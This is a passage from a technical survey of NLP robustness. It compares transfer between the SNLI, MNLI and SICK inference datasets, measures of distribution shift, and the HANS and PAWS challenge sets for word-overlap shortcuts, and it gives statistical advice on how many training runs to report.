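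| MNLI → SNLI | 63.8 (9.3) | 65.3 (7.9) | 66.4 (10.4) | 68.5 (8.8) | 69.1 (11.1) | 80.4 (3.6) |
| MNLI → SICK | 54.1 (19.0) | 54.1 (19.1) | 47.9 (28.9) | 50.9 (26.4) | 51.4 (28.8) | 55.0 (29.0) |
| both → SNLI | 86.1 | 86.1 | 87.5 | 86.2 | 88.8 | 90.6 |
| both → SICK | 54.5 (31.6) | 55.0 (31.1) | 54.5 (33.0) | 54.6 (31.6) | 57.1 (31.7) | 59.1 (31.5) |

The results on SICK are even worse than they look, because always giving SICK's most common label scores about 57%, and only BERT trained on both corpora clearly beats that. SNLI and MNLI have about equal shares of each label, so label shift may explain some of the low accuracy.

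Talman, Celikkanat and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, repeated the test with RoBERTa-base, training it five times for each result. On average it scored 77.3% when trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, 82.8% when trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, and about 57% on SICK after training on either. The standard deviation between runs was 0.6 to 0.9 points on the other corpus and 0.2 to 0.3 on the corpus the model was trained on. A one-point difference on a transfer test is therefore weak evidence if each model was trained only once.

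They also averaged the model's weights over the course of training, which raised the SNLI-trained model's accuracy on MNLI by 2.4 points but its accuracy on SNLI by only 0.7. So even with the same data, some of the drop in accuracy from SNLI to MNLI depends on how one trains the model. Averaging made almost no difference to accuracy on SICK.

### Three baselines for one score

BERT trained on SNLI scores 75.5% on MNLI, 14.9 points less than on SNLI. This gap overstates how badly BERT generalises, because BERT trained on MNLI itself reaches only 84.0% on MNLI, so 6.4 points of the gap would remain even with MNLI training data.

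Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, illustrate this point with a thought experiment. A model trained on corpus A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. If the same model trained on B would score 80 on B, the shift accounts for only 5 points of the 15-point drop. If the same model trained on C would score 70 on C, the model trained on A does 5 points better on C than the one trained on C itself.

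Write $A_{ST}$ for the accuracy of a model trained on the source corpus $S$ and tested on the target corpus $T$. Calderon and colleagues define two drops:

$$\text{source drop} = A_{SS} - A_{ST}, \qquad \text{target drop} = A_{TT} - A_{ST}.$$

It follows that

$$\text{source drop} = \text{target drop} + (A_{SS} - A_{TT}).$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the two ordinary test scores. It involves no transfer at all, yet it can make up much of the source drop. The next table splits the SNLI and MNLI results this way. (The drops for RoBERTa come from the 2023 experiment.)

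| | SNLI → MNLI, source drop | SNLI → MNLI, target drop | MNLI → SNLI, source drop | MNLI → SNLI, target drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiLSTM-max | 30.4 | 17.4 | 9.3 | 22.3 |
| HBMP | 30.3 | 16.9 | 7.9 | 21.3 |
| ESIM | 28.8 | 17.6 | 10.4 | 21.6 |
| KIM | 26.9 | 15.6 | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| ESIM + ELMo | 24.4 | 16.0 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| BERT | 14.9 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 13.5 | 9.2 | 3.7 | 8.0 |

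Talman and Chatzikyriakidis concluded that transfer from SNLI to MNLI works worse than the reverse, and that training on several genres helps. Every model does have a larger source drop from SNLI to MNLI. But all six of their models have a larger target drop from MNLI to SNLI. RoBERTa, which wasn't one of the six, has a slightly larger target drop from SNLI to MNLI.

Averaging the two directions avoids the problem because the difference between the ordinary scores cancels out. For BERT, the two source drops and the two target drops both average 9.25 points. The average is 8.6 points for RoBERTa and between 18 and 20 for the four models that don't use a pretrained language model.

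The target drop can also be misleading, because a model trained on SNLI learns SNLI's cues along with the task, and these cues raise its score on SNLI. Hypothesis-only classifiers do better on SNLI than on MNLI, which suggests that SNLI's cues are stronger. Some of BERT's 10-point drop from MNLI to SNLI may therefore come from shortcuts that raise the SNLI-trained model's score.

The third baseline is a model trained on both corpora. BERT scores 90.6% on SNLI after training on both and 90.4% after training on SNLI alone, so adding MNLI does not lower its accuracy on SNLI. The closest result for MNLI comes from Williams and colleagues, who trained ESIM on all of MNLI plus a fresh 15% of SNLI in each pass through the data. ESIM scored 72.4% on MNLI's matched test set, compared with 72.3% without SNLI. One model can evidently do well on both corpora, so the transfer loss comes from missing training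 examples rather than a limit on what the model can learn.

### When only the genre changes

MNLI's matched and mismatched test sets provide a milder shift. The mismatched set contains five genres that are not in the training data, but the same project collected all the data with nearly the same instructions. Scores barely fell on the new genres. ESIM trained on MNLI scored 72.3% on the matched test set and 72.1% on the mismatched one, and RoBERTa-base scored 86.5% and 86.3% on the corresponding development sets.

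Training on five genres may have helped the models on a sixth, so results from models trained on only one are also useful. Calderon and colleagues trained models on 50,000 examples from a single MNLI genre and tested them on each of five genres. RoBERTa-large had an average F1 score of 89.3 on its training genre and 87.8 on the others (F1 is similar to accuracy when labels are balanced). Its largest source drop was 4.8 points and its largest target drop was 2.9. The average drop across all their fine-tuned models was 2.7 points, far below the 8.6-point gap between SNLI and MNLI for RoBERTa-base.

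Williams and colleagues ran a similar test with a simple model that adds up the words in each sentence. When trained on telephone conversations, the model did almost a point better on face-to-face conversations than on telephone conversations. When trained on a sample of SNLI about the size of one MNLI genre, it did worse on every MNLI genre than when trained on any single MNLI genre. The size of the training set can't explain this difference. Either SNLI's captions differ more from all of these genres than the genres differ from each other, or something else separates the two corpora.

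### What else can cause the loss

A model may score lower on the other corpus because its items are harder. Williams and colleagues attribute MNLI's lower scores to its longer sentences and more varied language. People seem to find MNLI's labels about as clear as SNLI's, since an individual annotator's label matches the gold label 88.7% of the time in MNLI and 89.0% in SNLI. Harder items also lower the score of a model trained on the target corpus, so the target drop removes most of this effect.

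The same figures make label noise an unlikely explanation for the loss between SNLI and MNLI. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the target's labels are wrong at random, and a model's true accuracy is $a$. With three labels, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

If a model is right 90% of the time, noise alone would have to spoil about 12% of the labels to lower its accuracy by 10 points. If only one corpus had that much noise, its annotators should agree less often. But Talman and colleagues argue that disagreement more often reflects different readings of the sentences than mistakes.

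Agreement within each corpus can't rule out a difference in label conventions, because two groups of annotators may each be consistent and still disagree with each other. SNLI's instructions treat both sentences as descriptions of one scene, which is easy with a photo caption and harder with a sentence from a government report. Williams and colleagues expected this to cause problems in MNLI and were surprised that their annotators agreed so well. Models trained on both corpora score well, which suggests that the conventions are compatible, although a model could also learn to recognise captions and apply different conventions to them. A direct test would have annotators label some SNLI pairs using MNLI's instructions and some MNLI pairs using SNLI's.

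Labeling conventions clearly matter with SICK. In one of its pairs, one sentence describes a child running over fallen leaves and the other a child lying on a road covered with leaves. BERT trained on SNLI predicted "contradiction", which is right if both sentences describe the same child at the same moment, but SICK's label is neutral. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis infer that SICK uses a narrower notion of contradiction, closer to the logical one. Yet SICK also labels a pair as a contradiction when one sentence has a blond child going down a slide and the other a dark-haired child, which follows only if they are the same child.

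Other errors on SICK are unrelated to conventions. For example, HBMP trained on MNLI missed the entailment from a woman playing "a guitar which is electric" to her playing an electric guitar. Counting the errors for each combination of correct and predicted label helps estimate how much each kind of error contributes. If the convention is the main problem, most errors should be neutral pairs that the model labels as contradictions, and people who relabel those pairs under SNLI's instructions should often label them as contradictions too.

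### Cues that both corpora share

Cues are the remaining cause, and a transfer test can miss them completely. Suppose a cue appears in a share $q$ of the examples in both corpora, and a model always answers with the label that the cue suggests. The cue is right with probability $r_S$ in the source and $r_T$ in the target. On moving to the target, the model loses

$$q\,(r_S - r_T)$$

in accuracy because of the cue. If the cue appears in 20% of examples and is right 80% of the time in the source but 50% in the target, the loss is 6 points. If it is right 80% of the time in both, the loss is zero, even though the model follows the cue every time.

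SNLI and MNLI are a bad pair in this respect. Both projects gave workers nearly the same instructions, and the MNLI project modelled its page of questions and answers for workers on SNLI's. So although the workers were different people, they had the same easy ways of doing the job. Negation is one cue the two corpora share. In MNLI's development set, 48% of the examples with a negation are contradictions. Williams and colleagues trained three models on MNLI and found that all three did slightly better on examples with a negation than overall. They suspect that the models use negation as a sign of contradiction.

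Good transfer between SNLI and MNLI is therefore no evidence that a model has avoided the cues they share. A large drop doesn't show that cues caused it either, although Talman and Chatzikyriakidis raise the possibility that the two corpora have different artefacts. An easy further test is to train a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and run it on MNLI's hypotheses. If it beats the majority baseline, the two corpora share some cues, and the margin indicates how much a model could gain from them.

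### Measuring the distance between corpora

Predicting the loss from the texts alone would save a lot of labelling. Researchers have several measures of how far apart two corpora are.

The simplest compares word frequencies. If $p$ and $q$ are the two corpora's word distributions and $m$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{m(w)} + \tfrac12 \sum_w q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{m(w)}.$$

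A measure based on word frequencies is zero when each word is equally frequent in both corpora. Other measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent the meaning of a text. Taking the cosine of the angle between the average embeddings of the two corpora is quick, but it ignores how the texts in each corpus vary around the average.

MAUVE takes the spread into account. It sorts the embeddings of both corpora into clusters and computes the share of each corpus that falls in each cluster, which gives two distributions, $P$ and $Q$. It then forms mixtures $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$ and measures how far $P$ and $Q$ each diverge from the mixture as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is near 1 for very similar corpora and near 0 for corpora that hardly overlap.

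Perplexity measures how well a language model trained on one corpus predicts the other:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i})\Bigr),$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Higher values mean that the text is more surprising.

None of these measures uses the labels. If two corpora contained identical texts with different labels, the distance would be zero, but the transfer loss could be large.

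Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested whether models perform worse when the distance between training and test prompts is greater. They split real English prompts to OpenAI's chatbots by date, by type of user (how early people started and how much they wrote) and by place. In each of 192 settings, they trained one model on prompts from one part of the data and a second model, the oracle, on data that included the part used for testing. GPT-4o judged which model better answered new prompts from that part. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the first model lost.

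| Split by | MAUVE | Loss rate | Win rate | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 0.96 | – | – | – |

Within the split by time, distance and loss rate both rose as the gap between training and test prompts grew. Across the three splits, distance predicted the loss rate poorly. User groups were closer together than time periods, but their loss rate was twice as high.

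The design probably explains part of this. For the split by time, the oracle trained on all months up to the test month, so much of its data came from the same months as the other model's. For the split by user group, the oracle trained only on the test group, and the two models had no users in common. The loss rates of the different splits are therefore not comparable measures of damage. The overall loss rate of 73% also doesn't measure a fall in accuracy, because a slightly worse answer counts as a loss just as a useless one does.

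Perplexity did worst of the measures. It barely separated the shifted data from random samples, and was slightly lower for the user groups than for the random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models had seen so much text before this training that little in the prompts was hard to predict.

For NLI, Calderon and colleagues found that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between MNLI's genres barely correlated with the source drop (0.02) or the target drop (0.16). These drops are small, which leaves little to predict. In sentiment analysis, where the largest drops were much bigger, the correlation with the target drop was 0.73. They left out very common words before computing the divergence. Lists of such words usually include "not" and "no", so the measure may ignore words that matter as cues.

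### Old scores, new scores and the choice of test corpora

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, asked whether a model's accuracy on data like its training data predicts its accuracy on another dataset. They varied the model's size, the length of its training, the number of training examples and the number of weights that training could change. For most pairs of datasets, the two accuracies rose together along a straight line. Accuracy on the other dataset rose more slowly, so the gap widened as models improved.

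A method that makes models more robust should raise a model's score on the new data above what the line predicts from its score on the old data. If the score rises only as much as the line predicts, the method has made the model better in general but not more robust. Models with the same score on the old data can also score differently on the new data. KIM and ESIM with ELMo both score 88.6% on SNLI, but on MNLI KIM scores 61.7% and ESIM with ELMo scores 64.2%.

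The pattern has exceptions. Yuan and colleagues trained on MNLI and tested on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool a model. As accuracy on MNLI rose, accuracy on ANLI first fell and then recovered, but it stayed below 40%. One plausible reason is that a moderately good model makes the mistakes that ANLI's writers were looking for, while a poor one guesses.

Yuan and colleagues found the straight line by comparing different models on the same datasets, and better models tend to do better on all of them. Calderon and colleagues kept the model fixed and compared MNLI's genres, and hard genres are hard for every model. The score after transfer had a correlation of 0.82 with the score of a model trained on the target genre and −0.28 with the model's own score on its source genre. The negative correlation need not contradict the straight line, since it is across genres rather than models.

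Yuan and colleagues also propose rules for choosing the corpora. The training corpus should be large and varied. The test corpora should come from different sources, with at most one from each, and their average embeddings should be far from those of the training corpus. Among the candidates from one source, they prefer the one on which a trained model's performance drops most. For NLI, they therefore trained on MNLI and tested on ANLI, ContractNLI and WANLI, a dataset GPT-3 generated from difficult patterns in MNLI.

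Low similarity to the training corpus can't be the only criterion for choosing a test corpus. A model trained on Amazon reviews scored 75.2% on SST, a set of film reviews with a similarity of 34 out of 100 to the Amazon data. It scored only 47.4% on DynaSent, which is closer to the Amazon data, with a similarity of 57, but includes sentences written to fool a model.

Picking the test set with the largest drop creates a demanding benchmark, but that drop is a poor guide to how much performance a model would lose on typical new data. Picking this way also favours targets that are hard for every model, the same problem that affects the source drop. To estimate the typical drop, researchers should choose the test corpora before seeing any scores and have enough labelled data from each to train a model on it.

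For finding shortcuts, how people made the test corpus matters more than how much it differs from the training corpus. ContractNLI uses whole contracts as premises and pairs them all with the same fixed list of hypotheses. Nobody wrote those hypotheses to fit a label, so the writing habits that SNLI and MNLI share should help a model much less on ContractNLI. But the premises are also far longer than any in MNLI, which alone could cause a low score.

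## Testing on data where the cue points to the wrong label

Challenge sets can expose cues that SNLI and MNLI share, which testing transfer between the two datasets can't do. HANS is a challenge set for models trained on MNLI, and PAWS is one for models trained on QQP. Both target word overlap, because pairs of texts that share most of their words are usually labeled "entailment" in MNLI and "duplicate" in QQP.

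### Word overlap in MNLI and QQP

*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) measures overlap as the number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap averages 0.33 for entailments and 0.22 for other pairs in MNLI, and 0.51 for duplicates and 0.34 for non-duplicates in QQP.

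The cue is strongest when every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,419 such pairs in MNLI's training set. Of these, 2,158 are labeled entailment and 261 have another label, so answering "entailment" is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model could learn a separate rule for those and still use overlap to predict entailment for the rest.

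Such pairs make up only 0.6% of MNLI's training set. A model that always answered "entailment" for them would be wrong on 261 of 392,702 examples, or 0.07%. If the test data has a similar mix, this mistake lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so MNLI accuracy can't show whether a model makes it. Training on MNLI also does very little to correct it.

### Building HANS against MNLI

McCoy and colleagues defined three heuristics that a model might learn from MNLI for deciding when to answer "entailment". Each heuristic fails on some pairs.

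| Heuristic | A premise entails any hypothesis that... | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

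The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic. To separate the three, McCoy and colleagues made sure that no example for a broader heuristic also fits a narrower one.

For each heuristic, HANS has five templates in which "entailment" is the correct label and five in which it isn't. One template has the premise "The *noun 1* *preposition* the *noun 2* *verb*" and the hypothesis "The *noun 2* *verb*", which gives pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". There are 1,000 examples from each of the 30 templates, so HANS has 30,000 examples, half of them entailments.

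They also chose the vocabulary so that plausibility wouldn't reveal the label. Nearly any noun can be the subject or object of any verb, which rules out pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student". When an example depends on a verb's grammar, the verb appears at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the example needs.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. It merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into non-entailment because it is often unclear which of them fits a pair. For example, if the first sentence is "The judge helped the actor" and the second is "The actor helped the judge", both could be true, which suggests "neutral". But someone who hears the first sentence would usually assume that the help went only one way, so an MNLI annotator might choose "contradiction".

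A model trained on MNLI chooses among three labels, so its answers must be converted to entailment or non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues took the label with the highest probability and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. Adding the probabilities of those two labels instead would change the result if a model gave 40% to entailment and 30% to each of the others, but such cases were rare because the models almost always gave one label more than half of the probability.

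### Results by heuristic and correct label

McCoy and colleagues trained ESIM, BERT, Decomposable Attention (DA) and SPINN on MNLI. DA matches words in the two sentences without using their order, and SPINN uses a grammatical analysis of each sentence. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column averages the six HANS scores, each of which covers 5,000 examples.

| | MNLI | Entailment: overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent | All of HANS |
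| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

BERT's accuracy varied within each heuristic. It was right on 39% of pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of the pairs where the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

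The overall scores near 50% look like guessing, but the models weren't guessing. Write $a_E$ for accuracy on the entailments and $a_N$ for accuracy on the rest. Since the two halves are equally large,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a_E + a_N}{2}, \qquad \text{share answered "entailment"} = \frac{a_E + (1 - a_N)}{2}.$$

A model that guesses at random and a model that always answers "entailment" both score 50%. The first has $a_E = a_N = 0.5$ and answers "entailment" half the time, while the second has $a_E = 1$ and $a_N = 0$. For BERT, $a_E$ is about 0.97 and $a_N$ is 0.12, so it answered "entailment" on about 93% of HANS.

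Two very different models can have nearly the same total score on HANS. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) prompted BERT without any NLI training, and it scored 55.3%, almost the same as the MNLI-trained BERT in the table. But the prompted model scored 57.5% on entailments and 53.1% on the rest, so it had almost no preference for either label.

The same problem arises when someone tries to reduce a bias. Rajaee and colleagues tested product of experts, a training method that discounts what a weaker model can already predict. It raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailments from 29.3% to 62.2% but lowered its accuracy on entailments from 98.5% to 71.6%. Overall accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 66.9%. Most of the change came from BERT answering "entailment" less often, not from telling the two labels apart better.

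### Building PAWS against QQP

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but mean different things. Such pairs are rare in QQP. According to Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, only about 1,000 of QQP's 400,000 pairs have exactly the same words on both sides, and 80% of those are paraphrases. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who predicted QQP labels from counts.)

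To get more non-paraphrases with high overlap, they swapped words within existing questions.

1. A program labels each word with its part of speech and marks names of people, places and organisations. The sequence of labels becomes a template.
2. The program refills the template with the question's own words, putting each in a slot with the right label. "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?"
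3. A language model scores the results for naturalness. The program keeps the best new question if it is not much less natural than the original.
4. People accept, correct or reject the new question without seeing the original.
5. Five people judge whether the two questions are paraphrases. The pair stays in the dataset if at least four of them agree.

About 3% of the candidates passed the first three steps. Of the 16,280 QQP pairs that did, people rejected 1,955 and corrected 3,626. Judges called 67% of the remaining pairs non-paraphrases. The 12,665 pairs that met the agreement rule form PAWS-QQP, with 11,988 for training and 677 for testing.

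Swapping words in Wikipedia sentences produced even fewer paraphrases, so Zhang, Baldridge and He also used back-translation. They translated sentences into German and back, and kept results that used nearly the same words, preferring those with a different word order. Judges called 95% of these pairs paraphrases. PAWS-QQP has no back-translated pairs because the translation systems did poorly on Quora questions. In total, PAWS has 108,463 pairs from Quora and Wikipedia.

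They trained six models on QQP and tested them on the 677 pairs, then added the PAWS-QQP training pairs to the training data and tested the models again. BOW is a simple bag-of-words model, BiLSTM reads each question in order, and DIIN compares the two questions word by word, using a deeper network than ESIM's.

| Accuracy (%) | QQP | PAWS-QQP before | PAWS-QQP after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BOW | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
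| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| DA | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

All six models scored under 40% at first. BERT then rose to 85%, and its accuracy on QQP stayed at 90.5%.

The baselines here differ from those on HANS, because only 31.3% of PAWS-QQP pairs are paraphrases. If the 677 test pairs have the same mix, a model that always answers "paraphrase" would score about 31%, and one that always answers "non-paraphrase" would score about 69%. ESIM and DA remain below 69% after the extra training, so some of their gain may come from answering "non-paraphrase" more often. BERT and DIIN clearly learned more than to give that answer more often.

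In another experiment, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy is 91.3% on QQP and 32.2% on the 677 pairs. Their averages over several runs are 90.9% and 34.5%. The margin of error on the 677 pairs is about 3.5 points, so 32.2% is indistinguishable from the accuracy of always answering "paraphrase".

Zhang, Baldridge and He also measured how well the models rank paraphrases above non-paraphrases, using the area under the precision–recall curve. A random ranking would get about 31%. BERT got 35.1% before the extra training and 83.1% after it. Before that training, BERT's scores contained almost no information about which pairs were paraphrases, so changing the threshold for labelling a pair a paraphrase would not have fixed its first result.

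### Four readings of a low score

A low score on HANS or PAWS could mean that the model learned a shortcut from the correlation between word overlap and the label. The one-sided errors fit this explanation well. People don't make such one-sided errors. On a sample of HANS, Mechanical Turk workers were right on 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments.

Alternatively, the training data may have lacked the relevant examples. A model trained on very few pairs with the subject and object swapped may have no rule for them and fall back on how similar the sentences look. Unlike a shortcut, this problem would remain even if the correlation between overlap and label were removed. Rajaee and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained BERT on small samples in which each label had the same mix of high and low overlap. In one such setting, BERT was still right on 95.7% of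 HANS entailments but only 7.7% of non-entailments. The results varied a lot between samples, and balancing usually reduced the bias somewhat, so the correlation probably matters too.

The sentences may also be unnatural. "The senators paid in the office danced" is grammatical, but many readers stumble over it. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76% on HANS, even after McCoy and colleagues discarded 105 of 200 participants for failing simple checks, while people from the same population had scored 92% on MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS, so its labels are sound, though people in a hurry find it hard. BERT also failed on plain sentences such as "The lawyer called the judge", which odd wording can't explain. It fails on sentences that people wrote, too. In SNLI, it was right on only 13.3% of the non-entailments whose hypotheses use only words from the premise, though Rajaee and colleagues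 warn that some of these rare cases are mislabeled.

Finally, the people who labelled the challenge set may have followed a different convention. Merging the labels resolves the most likely disagreement in HANS. The risk is greater for PAWS, because whether two questions count as duplicates on Quora depends on what the asker wants. Someone who asks why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music would probably accept an answer to the reversed question. PAWS judges split three to two on that pair, and the agreement rule removed it. But five judges can agree and still be stricter than Quora's annotators. PAWS judges could test this directly by relabelling the 1,000 or so QQP pairs with identical words. If they called far more than 20% of them non-paraphrases, the conventions would differ.

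### A little extra training

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed a test that helps choose between these readings. A researcher takes a model trained on the original dataset, trains it further on a small number of challenge examples, and tests it again on both datasets. This further training stops when the score on the original development data has not improved for five passes.

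| Challenge score | Original score | Readings it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| rises to near the original score | stays the same | shortcut or missing examples |
| stays low | stays the same | the model can't learn the distinction, or needs much more data |
| usually rises | falls | different label conventions, different label proportions, or a cue in the challenge set itself |

They tried this with ESIM and DA on "stress tests" for NLI. One test adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, which introduces a negation but leaves the correct label unchanged. Another adds "and true is true", which lowers word overlap. With only 100 examples from either test, ESIM closed more than 90% of the gap and kept its accuracy on MNLI.

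Misspelled words gave the second pattern in the table. Extra training barely helped, even for a version of ESIM that processed individual letters. The result therefore depends on the kind of unnatural text, since a model can quickly learn to ignore a fixed phrase but not to recognize words despite varied misspellings.

A test of numerical reasoning gave the third pattern. ESIM closed the entire gap with 100 examples, but its accuracy on MNLI fell substantially. Learning arithmetic from so few examples is implausible, and Liu and colleagues found a simpler explanation in an artefact of the challenge set itself. The phrases "more than" and "less than" appear in 35% of its hypotheses, and 95% of those are neutral. Three simple rules of this kind score over 80%. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for inference from tables, where training on 100 to 300 altered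 examples raised accuracy on altered examples but lowered it on the original tests.

The method cannot distinguish a shortcut from missing training examples, since adding a few new examples can fix either. It is also uninformative when nearly all the challenge examples have the same label, because the model can just learn to give that label.

Liu and colleagues did not test HANS or PAWS, but the teams that built those datasets ran larger versions of the experiment. McCoy and colleagues retrained their models on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples made from the HANS templates. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. DA reached only 26% on the non-entailed overlap examples, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. DA ignores word order, so it cannot learn to tell "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge", however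 much data it is trained on. The bag-of-words model on PAWS has much the same limit.

For BERT, these results point to the training data, but a score of 100% on familiar templates may only show that it learned the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some templates out of the extra training. When they left out the subject–object swaps, BERT still went from 0% to 100% on them, so it had learned something general. But when they left out either the passives that were entailments or the passives that weren't, BERT scored 0% on the missing kind. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, which was to give passive premises whichever label they had in training.

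They also tested BERT on comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", which do not occur in HANS. Its accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short non-entailed pairs, but it rose only from 26% to 33% on long ones. Training on PAWS also carries over in part. Training DIIN on Quora swaps raised its ranking score on the Wikipedia pairs from 46.0% to 70.5%, while training on Wikipedia pairs raised it to 92.9%.

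BERT and DIIN needed about 6,000 PAWS pairs to raise their ranking scores from around 30% to 74%, and they were still improving. Only 100 examples were enough for "and true is true", so the weakness on word order is not easy to fix.

The test should hold out some templates and include a control that uses ordinary data. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues gave BERT extra training on 63,390 randomly chosen MNLI examples, its HANS accuracy rose only from 62.9% to 63.6%. It rose to 70.5% when they instead used the same number of MNLI examples that a simple model had forgotten or never learned. They did not train BERT on any HANS examples, so MNLI must already contain some of the information needed for HANS.

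### How many runs to report

The result of a single training run can be badly misleading on these tests. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on HANS's non-entailed overlap examples ranged from 5% to 55%. On the subject–object swaps alone, scores ranged from 0% to 66%, so the 0% from the original HANS experiment was partly bad luck.

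Some variation between runs is normal. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.80 points over 1,000 runs of BERT-base on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. On the non-entailed overlap examples in HANS, the standard deviation was 12 points.

The reason is that HANS examples are so alike. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, split the variance of a score into two parts. Let $c_i$ be 1 if a run gets example $i$ right and 0 if not. With $n$ examples,

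$$\text{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Bigl[\sum_i \text{Var}(c_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \text{Cov}(c_i, c_j)\Bigr].$$

The second sum is large when examples tend to be right or wrong together, and they found that it causes most of the instability. The average score on the 5,000 non-entailed overlap examples is 28%. If each example independently had that chance of being right, the standard deviation would be

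$$\sqrt{\frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{5000}} \approx 0.006,$$

or 0.6 points. The real figure of 12 points is what one would expect from about 14 independent examples. Generating more sentences from the same templates would therefore not make the score any steadier.

More runs do help. With $k$ runs and a standard deviation of $s$, the average has a 95% margin of error of about $1.96\,s/\sqrt{k}$. For a margin of $m$, one needs

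$$k \approx \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{m}\right)^2.$$

| Non-entailed HANS examples | Mean | Standard deviation | Runs for ±10 points | Runs for ±5 | Runs for ±2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | 28% | 12 points | 6 | 23 | 139 |
| Constituent | 13% | 4 points | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 5% | 2 points | 1 | 1 | 4 |

These numbers assume that the standard deviation is known. Estimating it from the same runs widens the margin to about ±15 points with five runs and ±9 with ten. Comparing two training methods takes more runs, about 23 per method for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points on the overlap examples.

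Ten runs is a sensible minimum for a HANS result, or about 25 if the conclusion depends on the overlap examples. It is best to show every run as well as the average, because an average may mix two kinds of model. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models. Those that did relatively well on the overlap examples and those that failed occupied separate regions of the space of possible weights.

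Choosing the run with the best MNLI score can't replace testing on such data, because Zhou and colleagues found that scores on MNLI and on many of these test sets are barely correlated during training. They also report only a 4-point gap between the best and worst of ten runs on HANS as a whole, but this overall score hides much of the variation because the unstable overlap examples make up a sixth of the set.

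Averaging over more runs doesn't remove differences caused by how two groups train their models. BERT averaged about 15% on all the non-entailed HANS examples over 100 runs by McCoy and colleagues, but 29% over three runs by Rajaee and colleagues, whose results had a spread of only 4.6 points. Any claim that a method improves on BERT needs a BERT baseline trained with the same code and settings.

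### The opposite bias at low overlap

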